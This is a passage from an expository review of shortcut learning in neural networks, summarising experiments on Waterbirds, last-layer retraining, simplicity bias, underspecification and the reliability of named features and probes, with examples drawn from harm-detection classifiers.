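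When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut cue was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue. When the shortcut cue was 64 times as large and 85% predictive, their excess reliance on it grew as the experimenters added layers. Networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed little excess reliance.

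Image models showed the same tendency. When the colours of a circle and a square carried the two cues, a ResNet-18 favoured the bigger shape even when its colour was less predictive. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. But availability may not be fully separable from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut's correlation with the true label became stronger.

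Experimenters have also run such contests on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using pairs of text properties. In one, the training passages in one class were all Spanish code and those in the other were all English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that the classifier had learned to detect the language rather than the code. The experimenters ran 1,326 contests using 37 properties, training each classifier either by adjusting the whole model or by fitting a linear probe to its activations.

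They could summarise the results by giving each property a single number, its feature strength, similar to a chess rating. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for the adjusted models and 96.5% for the probes. Language was among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, though harmfulness did better in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. For probes, a property's strength was close to a measure of how much it moved the average activations. Naming the intended property in the prompt often helped the adjusted models learn it, but barely changed the probes. An AI system did most of the coding, and the experimenters think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, so the overall ranking deserves more trust than any single result.

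The probe results seem to conflict with those of Hermann and colleagues, whose linear models had little bias towards the larger cue. The data probably explain the difference. Each of their cues sometimes disagreed with the label, so a linear classifier could learn how reliable each one was. In the text experiment, both properties matched the training labels perfectly. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives this contrast for a simple linear model, in which a cue's influence depends on its reliability when the cues are imperfect and on the square of its size when they are perfect. A sample in which all the harmful requests share one team's style may be close to the case of perfect cues, and a probe trained on it could easily rely more on the style than on the harmfulness.

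### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may have learned little about birds, or it may have learned to recognise them but given that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for the second possibility by testing networks trained on Waterbirds with images of birds on a plain grey background.

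| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, with landscapes | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well once the misleading background was gone, including the one that had never seen an exception.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to recover this ability with the backgrounds still in place. They replaced the classifier's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations for each class, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the new layer on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

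They did this for Waterbirds and for three datasets in which nobody had planted the correlation. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the possible cue is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

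| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network, had similar worst-group scores. The average fell because the shortcut helps on the usual mixture. The gains were smaller on the two text datasets, so either the networks for those datasets represent the intended property less well or a linear layer can't fully extract it.

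The Waterbirds networks began with weights from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may have kept what they already knew. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy cue in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder, intended one in the bottom half. When the two cues always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit in the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed clothes or other digits. It failed when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, the hardest of the three tasks, but succeeded there too when just 1% of the training images broke the correlation.

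The last layer is essentially a linear probe on the activations below it, so this experiment also helps to distinguish readout error from model error. The original Waterbirds classifier as a whole still shows model error, since its answers depend on the background. But the activations already contain good information about the bird, and most of the fault lies in how the last layer weights them. Likewise, if a direction named "harm" fails on new requests, a better direction may exist in the same layer. With the cars and trucks, however, new last-layer weights were not enough, and the fault was in the representation.

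The bird was easy to read from the network's activations, but the original last layer still let the background override it in many images, so finding a better direction doesn't show that the network had been using it all along. Finding that direction also took examples in which the bird and background didn't match, and collecting those required knowing that the background was the problem.

Retraining the last layer has also been less successful when the cue runs through whole images. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on them gave 81.4%.

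### Fixing one shortcut at a time

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found one already in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar transparent watermark to every test picture.

With the watermark added, ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only about 7.6 percentage points, so much of the loss may have come from the watermark obscuring the object. The result for real cartons is better evidence of a shortcut. ResNet-50's accuracy on them was 40 percentage points higher with the watermark, and obscuring a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, also gained 12 to 16 points.

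Li and colleagues then retrained last layers on images altered to weaken one shortcut, and checked whether reliance on the others changed. Altering the textures made the network less reliant on texture, but increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36. They call this a game of Whac-A-Mole, because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. However, ImageNet's test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

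Their planted dataset, UrbanCars, shows the effect much more clearly. Each image has a city car or a country car in the centre, a background, and an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. The table gives accuracies calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report.

| Training | Usual mixture | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
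|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subset balanced for background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subset balanced for object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subset balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| New last layer, balanced for both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Balancing the training images for the object made the network's predictions almost independent of the object, but its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that correcting for one shortcut made the network rely more on the other.

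Alavi offers a different explanation, in which the network doesn't have to rely on the background any more than before. Suppose the car contributes 4 points towards the right answer, and the background contributes 6 and the object 5, each counting for the right answer if it matches the car and against it if it doesn't. When only the background is mismatched, the total is 4 − 6 + 5 = 3, and the answer is right. If training removes the object's influence, the total falls to 4 − 6 = −2, and the answer is wrong. The background has the same effect as before, but the object no longer cancels out part of it. When both cues are mismatched, removing the object's influence improves the total from −7 to −2.

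The UrbanCars figures fit this account well. After balancing for the object, accuracy was nearly the same whether only the background was mismatched (32.9%) or both cues were (30.7%), as expected if the object no longer matters. Accuracy with both mismatched also rose slightly, from 28.4% to 30.7%. A large increase in reliance on the background would probably have lowered it. Under either explanation, fixing a real fault in a classifier can make it less accurate on some inputs.

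Training a new last layer helped much less here than in Waterbirds. Even when the training data balanced both cues, accuracy was only 44.5% on images where both were mismatched. Li and colleagues reached 90.8% by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining their answers, but this required knowing in advance which kinds of shortcut were present.

### Looking for the shortcut in neurons and directions

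Researchers could switch off a shortcut if a few neurons encoded it and nothing else. Le and colleagues looked for such neurons in networks that detect skin cancer. In their data, coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so they pasted patches onto malignant images to test the networks. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one.

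For each neuron in the layer before the output, they used heatmaps to find the parts of the image that most affected the neuron, and measured what fraction of that area lay on the patch. The average fraction ranged from 0 to 0.8 across neurons. Some neurons responded mainly to the patch and others to the lesion, while a middle group switched between the two from image to image.

Switching off every neuron that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to 40%. Replacing the last layer alone raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. So the neurons that responded mainly to the patch accounted for only a small part of the problem. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, had no such clear set of neurons. The method also requires the cue and the object to occupy different parts of the image, so it couldn't separate a lesion's shape from its texture.

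Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, compared directions instead of neurons. He trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive from negative sentences. In some runs the negative training sentences were in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In others, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". He then fitted one linear probe for the sentiment and another for the planted cue, and calculated

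|cos(w_c, w_s)|

where w_c and w_s are the weights of the two probes. The result is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

When 99% of the training sentences had the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is about chance. In a separate set of runs with more training data, the cosine between the shortcut's direction and the intended concept's was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma for capitals, but less than 0.01 in both models for speaker labels. Penalising this overlap during training raised accuracy on ordinary sentences by 10 points for capitals but did almost nothing for speaker labels. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with that of the intended concept, and that being easy to decode is not enough to make it harmful.

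Singh's own results don't fully support this. Llama did 30 points worse on ordinary sentences than on sentences with the speaker cue, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular. A third shortcut, based on the words two sentences share, had a higher cosine but a gap of only 15 points. So a low cosine doesn't show that a shortcut is harmless. Singh also used a single random seed and fitted the sentiment probes on about 100 sentences, which is very few for directions with over a thousand entries.

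Both methods start from a cue the experimenter already knows. The research group bit-ml describes a 2026 method, BEE, that searches for unknown cues. It represents images and words in a shared space, sets a classifier's initial weights for each class to the position of the class name, and trains the classifier. It then lists the irrelevant concepts that ended up unusually close to one class's weights. BEE doesn't need examples in which the shortcut fails. But it can find only concepts on its list of candidates, and it relies on each word's direction representing what the word means.

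### Few, known and simple cues

Experimenters usually plant one or two cues, and the methods that work best depend on there being so few. Balancing a dataset across two classes and two cues with two values each takes eight groups of images. Ten such cues would take 2,048. Images that contradict every cue also become rarer as cues are added. If each cue independently matches the label 95% of the time, one image in 400 contradicts both of two cues, but only about one in three million contradicts all of five. Researchers also know little about how cues combine. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing shortcuts in transformers, hypothesizes that adding a weak shortcut may lower reliance on a strong one.

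Even Waterbirds contains an unintended cue. About 77% of its training images show landbirds, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that this majority acted as a second shortcut. So a model can score well on images with mismatched backgrounds and still rely on another shortcut. According to Steinmann and colleagues, it is also unclear how to remove shortcuts from models trained first on large general datasets and then on a small specific one, as most current language models are.

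Planted cues are also easy to change without changing the intended cue. An experimenter can replace the lake behind a bird with grey and leave the bird as it was. It is much harder to remove the hostility from a threat and be sure that the new version is equally harmful, and mistakes in such edits can sharply reduce accuracy. In one of Alavi's simulations, with 1,000 training examples and no other label noise, a single edit that changed the intended property but kept the old label reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. A penalty on large weights made the classifier more robust to such mistakes.

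## Why agreement on the training distribution does not fix the rule learned

In Waterbirds, the bird always agrees with the label, so a network could have classified every training image correctly without using the background. In many real datasets, the intended cue is only partly reliable, so using the shortcut can give a lower training loss than using the intended cue.

### When the shortcut is the more reliable cue

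Suppose half the requests in a collection have the label "harmful" and half the label "harmless", and a network can read two cues from each request. The intended cue agrees with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut cue 95% of the time. Among requests with the same label, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether the other is. The most accurate way to combine such cues is to give each one a weight equal to its log odds,

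ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the cue is right. The weights are 2.20 for the intended cue and 2.94 for the shortcut.

The rule always gives the shortcut's answer, because the shortcut's weight of 2.94 is larger than the intended cue's weight of 2.20. The intended cue affects only the rule's confidence. The odds that the answer is right are 171 to 1 when the cues agree and about 2 to 1 when they conflict.

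| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Accuracy of the best training rule | Accuracy of the intended cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, at random | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, reversed | 5% | 90% |

More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the learned rule is already the best one for that kind of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. One of their examples is the ink that doctors draw beside skin lesions. The doctor who marked a lesion may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even a model that read the lesion perfectly would be more accurate if it also used the ink.

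The outcome depends on how much of the intended evidence the network can detect. If it can detect a second intended cue, also 90% reliable and independent of the others, the two intended cues together outweigh the shortcut by 4.39 to 2.94 in log-odds. The best rule is then a majority vote of the three cues, which is 98.1% accurate in training, 90% when the shortcut becomes random and 81.9% when it reverses.

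All these percentages measure agreement with the labels, which may differ from agreement with harm. Suppose hurried annotators judged requests mostly by hostile wording. A rule based on wording might then match their labels 95% of the time, and a rule based on actual harmfulness only 90%, even if the network could recognise harm perfectly. The network is trained to fit the labels, so it would learn the wording rule. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the same annotators labelled the test requests and the wording rule would score higher there too. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, a model that learns to sort birds receives images and labels but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird.

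### A preference for simple cues

When several cues predict the labels perfectly, their reliability can't determine which one a model learns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this case using artificial data in which the cues differed only in simplicity. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that cue alone. A linear cue is high for one class and low for the other, so one threshold separates them. In a five-band cue, the two classes alternate along the scale, so separating them takes four thresholds.

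Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each example had one linear cue and 49 five-band cues, and any one of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they scrambled a cue by replacing its values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. Scrambling all 49 five-band cues didn't change the predictions, but scrambling only the linear cue reduced accuracy to chance. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear cue from the dataset, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the five-band cues, so they were able to learn them.

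The same result held for images. When a handwritten digit appeared above a photograph of a car or truck, several standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the photograph was the only useful cue.

Networks could prefer a simpler cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear cue was only 95% predictive, while the other cues, now with seven bands, were still perfectly predictive. The networks still used the linear cue and scored about 95% on new data from the same source, so their preference for simplicity lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift. Adjusting the training settings didn't help. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds networks did.

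Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear cue, a three-band cue and noise. The weights on the linear cue grew large, while those on the three-band cue barely changed. Roughly, this is because the early change in a cue's weights depends on how much the cue's average differs between the classes. In a three-band cue, one class lies in the middle and the other at both ends. If the two ends are equally common, both classes have the same average, so the cue does not move its weights at first.

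How simple a rule is also depends on the form of the network's input. The star-and-moon network's location rule sounds complicated in words, but a single weighted sum of the pixels can implement it, with positive weights in the top right and bottom left quarters of the image and negative weights in the other two. For a probe, whose inputs are activations, a simple property is one that the model represents along a single direction. The availability experiments described earlier measured a related preference directly.

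*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit networks' preference for simple rules with helping them generalise, as a form of Occam's razor. The preference helps by ruling out contrived rules that happen to fit the training data, but it favours the intended rule only if no shortcut is simpler.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Waterbirds fits neither of these explanations completely, because only the bird is a perfect cue there. The bird may be more complicated to recognise than the background, but classifiers can rely on a shortcut even without that difference. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses tasks in which the intended cue is perfect and a linear classifier can use it, while the shortcut is only partly predictive. The paper identifies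 two reasons why linear classifiers can still rely on the shortcut.

One reason is geometric. Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels using two scores. The shape score is always positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background score is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The least clear cow on grass has a shape score of 0.1, while the least clear of the few cows on sand has a shape score of 1. Camels on sand have the same scores as cows on grass with the signs reversed, and camels on grass likewise match cows on sand. The classifier multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The goal of training is to find the smallest weights that give every cow a total of at least 1 and every camel a total of at most −1. Linear classifiers tend towards this solution if gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, runs long enough.

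Using shape alone requires a weight of 10, because the unclear cow has a shape score of only 0.1. Weights of 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on background also work. The unclear cow on grass gets 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and the cow on sand gets 1.82 − 0.82 = 1. The combined size of these weights is about 2, so training favors them over a weight of 10. But the classifier will then mistake a new cow on sand for a camel if its shape score is below 0.45.

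The argument requires the common combinations to contain harder examples than the rare ones. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate two classes of images grew with the number of images, perhaps because larger collections include more unusual pictures. They took this as given and proved bounds on the shortcut's weight w. If q is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples (both using only intended cues), then

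1 − 2√q ≤ w ≤ 1/q − 1

When there are very few exceptions, q is close to 0 and w must be near 1 or above, which is enough to overturn many answers when the shortcut reverses. When the exceptions are about as demanding as the whole dataset, q is close to 1 and w must be close to 0. In the cow example, q is 0.1 and the bounds allow w to be anything from 0.37 to 9.

The other reason is statistical, and it applies even without harder examples. At the start of training, every example pulls on the weights about equally. If the background matches the label in 95% of examples, those examples pull its weight up and the other 5% pull it down. The net pull is 0.90, compared with 1 for the shape, which always matches the label. Training would eventually remove the background's influence, but the pulls weaken as the classifier improves. The background's relative influence then falls in proportion to 1/ln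 t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To test this in neural networks, they made a dataset in which each image appeared twice, once with a shortcut that matched its label and once with a shortcut that didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new hard examples, so the geometry stays the same. Even so, networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the original data. Training a probe on requests that include many near-copies of one hostile template might have a similar effect.

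Linear classifiers on these easy tasks use the shortcut only when at least one of the two causes is present. Networks on real images also fail in other ways. In one experiment, most of the cat and dog photographs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which people can't see in the images. Checking that an obvious cue is balanced across the labels therefore isn't always enough.

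### Equally accurate models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that repeating the same training often produces models with different failures, which suggests that no single rule was clearly best for the data and the learner. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere.

An epidemic model illustrates how rules that agree on the training data can differ outside it. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person remains infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and about 5% in the second.

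They looked for the same ambiguity in neural networks by repeating the training and changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Fifty ResNet-50 networks all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points), but they averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions (standard deviation 2.4 points). Accuracy on the ordinary pictures didn't predict which networks would do better on the altered ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, two of these networks classified 51% of the pictures differently, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

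Every network lost more than 50 points to pixelation, though, and the seed changed that loss by only a few points. Some of the loss must come from the missing detail, and some perhaps from biases that all fifty networks share. Models from repeated training runs can therefore agree under shift without having learned the intended rule. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, consistently relied on the same simple cue.

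For shortcuts in text, the seed mattered more. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each copy to particular tasks 20 times. On one task, deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all the resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the models on sentences in which grammar settled the answer but stereotypes about professions could sway a model, and measured how closely each model's preferences followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted where in that range its correlation fell. On a task of judging whether two sentences are similar, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

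BERT is small and old by current standards, so these ranges may not apply to newer models. But they show that held-out accuracy can stay nearly constant while reliance on a known shortcut varies widely.

### Conditions under which a rule carries over

Learned rules can still work on new kinds of data. A cat classifier rarely fails because one corner pixel has changed colour, even if that pixel was red in every training image. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) ask what justifies expecting the classifier to keep working, since a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel isn't red fits the training images just as well. This is a modern form of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle.

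Their answer is sparsity, meaning that a rule depends on few of the input's features. The ordinary rule uses only the animal, and the contrived one also uses the pixel. Their main theorem considers inputs with n features and assumes that the true rule uses at most k of them. It concerns every rule that also uses at most k features and gets all the training labels right. Given roughly

(d + k log n) / ε

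training examples, with high probability all such rules have an error of at most ε on the new data, provided that the features used by the true rule and the learned rule have the same joint distribution there as in training. All other features can change in any way. The number d measures how flexible the rules on k features are, and the formula leaves out some constants and logarithms. The proof is short. Neither rule can detect a change in features it doesn't use, so for comparing the two, the new data are no different from the training data.

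The condition has to cover the learned rule's features as well as the true rule's, so the theorem doesn't apply to the typical shortcut. If the true rule uses a cow's shape and the learned rule uses grass, the theorem requires shape and grass to occur together as they did in training, and a cow on a beach breaks that condition. Sparsity doesn't help choose between the rules, since each uses one feature.

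A more general version of the theorem allows the new data to differ somewhat from the training data. Every combination of the relevant features that is common in the new data must have appeared in training at least r times as often as it does there, and the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 1/r. Suppose 5% of training images have a mismatched background and half of the new ones do. Then r is 0.1, and about ten times as many examples are enough. However, the theorem covers only sparse rules that fit the mismatched images. It doesn't apply to a network that uses the background and memorises the mismatched images, because that network isn't sparse.

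Aaronson and colleagues also treat noisy labels, where no rule fits perfectly. Their bound is very weak in the example with 90% and 95% cues. When the shortcut becomes random, the bound guarantees only that the error of the best single-cue rule will not exceed about 89%, while the actual error is 50%.

To illustrate the theorem, Aaronson and colleagues predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, training on census data from California and testing on Texas. They varied a penalty that limits how many of 711 columns the classifier uses. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. On held-out Californians, the two classifiers scored 87.5% and 87.6%, so in-distribution testing missed the drop in Texas. Sparsity may not explain all of that drop, because the penalty also limits the size of the weights. The final relaxation of the penalty lowered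 accuracy in Texas from 79.0% to 77.3% while adding only about one column. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, and they didn't check the theorem's condition on joint distributions.

A concept such as harm might satisfy some of these assumptions. It is unlikely to depend on only a few words, because whether instructions for mixing chemicals are harmful depends on the substances, the amounts and the purpose. It might depend on a few directions in a language model's activations. Another version of the theorem covers such rules, but it needs many more examples. The flexibility d of a linear classifier on activations with 4,000 entries is about 4,001, so the theorem would give no guarantee from a few hundred labelled requests.

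The overlap condition is harder to satisfy, particularly where people most want to rely on the concept's name. Someone trying to get past a safety filter, for example, will look for phrasings the sample didn't contain. Researchers can check part of the condition without new labels by comparing readings along the learned direction on old and new requests. They can't do the same for the true rule because they don't know which features it uses.

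### What the theory leaves undecided

These results show which conditions favour a shortcut, but not how often large models learn one. Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Without one, researchers can't list the cues in ordinary text and rank them by simplicity.

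It is also unclear how training on vast amounts of text affects shortcut learning. Broad data should contain more cases where one cue appears without the other, such as polite threats and angry but harmless complaints. Both the two-cue calculation and the overlap condition suggest that this helps. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain systematic biases and rarely constrain a model enough without further assumptions. Whatever the language model has learned, a probe trained on a few hundred requests could still confuse harm with hostility.

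To predict a named feature's failure rate, we would need to know how reliable the competing cues were in the sample, how easily the learner could use each one, and how often they diverge in the text where people will apply the name. The theorems take these quantities as given, so we have to measure them on actual models and text.

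## Tests of named features inside networks

Researchers can test how well a feature's name fits by choosing the name from one set of inputs and checking what activates the feature on another. They have done this with song titles, birds' wings, horses, brackets and the first letters of words. People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a horse, so they can usually tell when a name like this is wrong.

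### One neuron, three patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the language model BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded BERT's 768 final-layer activations at the marker token that opens the input. They then picked neurons at random and read each neuron's ten most strongly activating sentences in a given collection.

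The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date, as in a sentence about a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a business card, a document or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only the Quora results could reasonably have named this neuron "song meanings".

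To check that neuron 221 was typical, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. For sets chosen using random directions in activation space, both annotators found a pattern in 82%. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

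Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how sentences are arranged in activation space. The four collections occupy separate regions, and a linear classifier can easily tell most of them apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The far end of almost any direction therefore falls near a cluster of similar sentences, and the annotators name that cluster. Unusual sentences reach the top especially often (the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences took 48% of the top places), but the effect remained when the experimenters removed them.

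A meaningful direction can be global or dataset-level. Moving along a global concept direction makes a concept more common from any starting point in activation space, while moving along a dataset-level concept direction does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. A concept can also be purely local, forming a cluster that no direction generally leads to.

To look for such directions, they used single words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted the sentences in a collection by a neuron's activation, divided the list into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the first group to the last. Between 23% and 30% of the word–neuron pairs passed this test in any one collection, but only 1.9% passed it in all four.

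Five groups in random order would pass in a single collection 1.7% of the time, but in all four independent collections only about once in 13 million tries. The 1.9% is therefore far above chance, and BERT does have some global directions, at least for common words such as "can" and "she". They are a small minority, since a trend found in one collection held in all four only about 7% of the time. That rate may be too low for named features, because nobody had selected these pairs as good matches.

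The mistake about neuron 221 was probably a readout error, because the local clusters suggest that BERT represented questions about songs as similar to one another. The error was to treat one neuron as the detector for such questions. A probe trained on song questions from several collections would have shown whether this explanation is correct.

### Units trained to match a concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of this problem even in concept bottleneck models, whose designers choose the names first and train a unit to match each one. They made heatmaps (saliency maps) for individual units, using the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. They computed the map for "leg colour" in three ways, and none highlighted the leg.

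The models had predicted the concept correctly on these training images. A unit could do that without using the wing, because Koh and colleagues had assigned the concept labels by species. Such a unit would fail on a bird whose wings are unusual for its species.

The maps are weak evidence that the units work this way. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A map also can't distinguish a unit that uses the bird's outline to locate the wing from one that infers the wing from the beak. Changing only the wing's colour would be a better test, much like swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. Until someone does this, the wing result is undetermined. If the units rely on the beak, it will count as a model error, because the network bases its answer on those units.

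Their experiment with knee X-rays gives firmer evidence. The task was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from ten clinical concepts, which had separate labels for each image. They trained networks with only one of these concepts in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from that concept's true value.

| How the predictor gets the concept | Error on the grade, across the ten concepts |
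|---|---|
| True value (oracle) | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Unit trained on the concept alone, grade predictor trained on true values | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Unit trained on the concept alone, grade predictor trained on the unit's output | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Unit trained on the concept and the grade together | 0.44 to 0.50 |

Joint training gave a much lower error than the true concept alone allows, so the unit must have carried other information about the grade. It could do this because the concept has only a few levels, while the unit can output any number. A person might read outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 as "level 1", but the next layer could use the difference to separate mild cases from severe ones.

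This is a model error, and it appeared without distribution shift. The network uses the named unit, but that unit contains information beyond the named concept. The size of the effect depends on how heavily training weights the concept labels, and Margeloiu and colleagues kept the weight that Koh and colleagues chose. Training the unit on the concept alone removed nearly all of this extra information, although it wouldn't stop a unit from learning a species cue.

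### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can do without being shown its concept. They used activations from a late layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and photographs in which people had outlined the objects. This gave them 148 concepts, including "building", "dog" and "car".

For the concept "horse", they first train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They run this probe on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing a horse. Then they train a second probe, using no images of horses, to separate these 50 false positives from the 50 horseless images in the first probe's training set. They test both probes on 100 images with horses and 100 without.

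Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.62. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often share a room, had a cosine similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations account for a significant part of the ordinary probes' accuracy.

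The cosine supports this less well than it seems to, because the procedure would produce some similarity anyway. Both probes have the same 50 negative images. Suppose each direction is simply the average of its positives minus the average of its negatives, and that the three groups of images differ only by chance. If a, b and c are the chance deviations in the three averages, the two directions are a − c and b − c. When the deviations are independent and of the same typical size s, in a space with many dimensions, the cosine is about

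s² / (s² + s²) = 0.5

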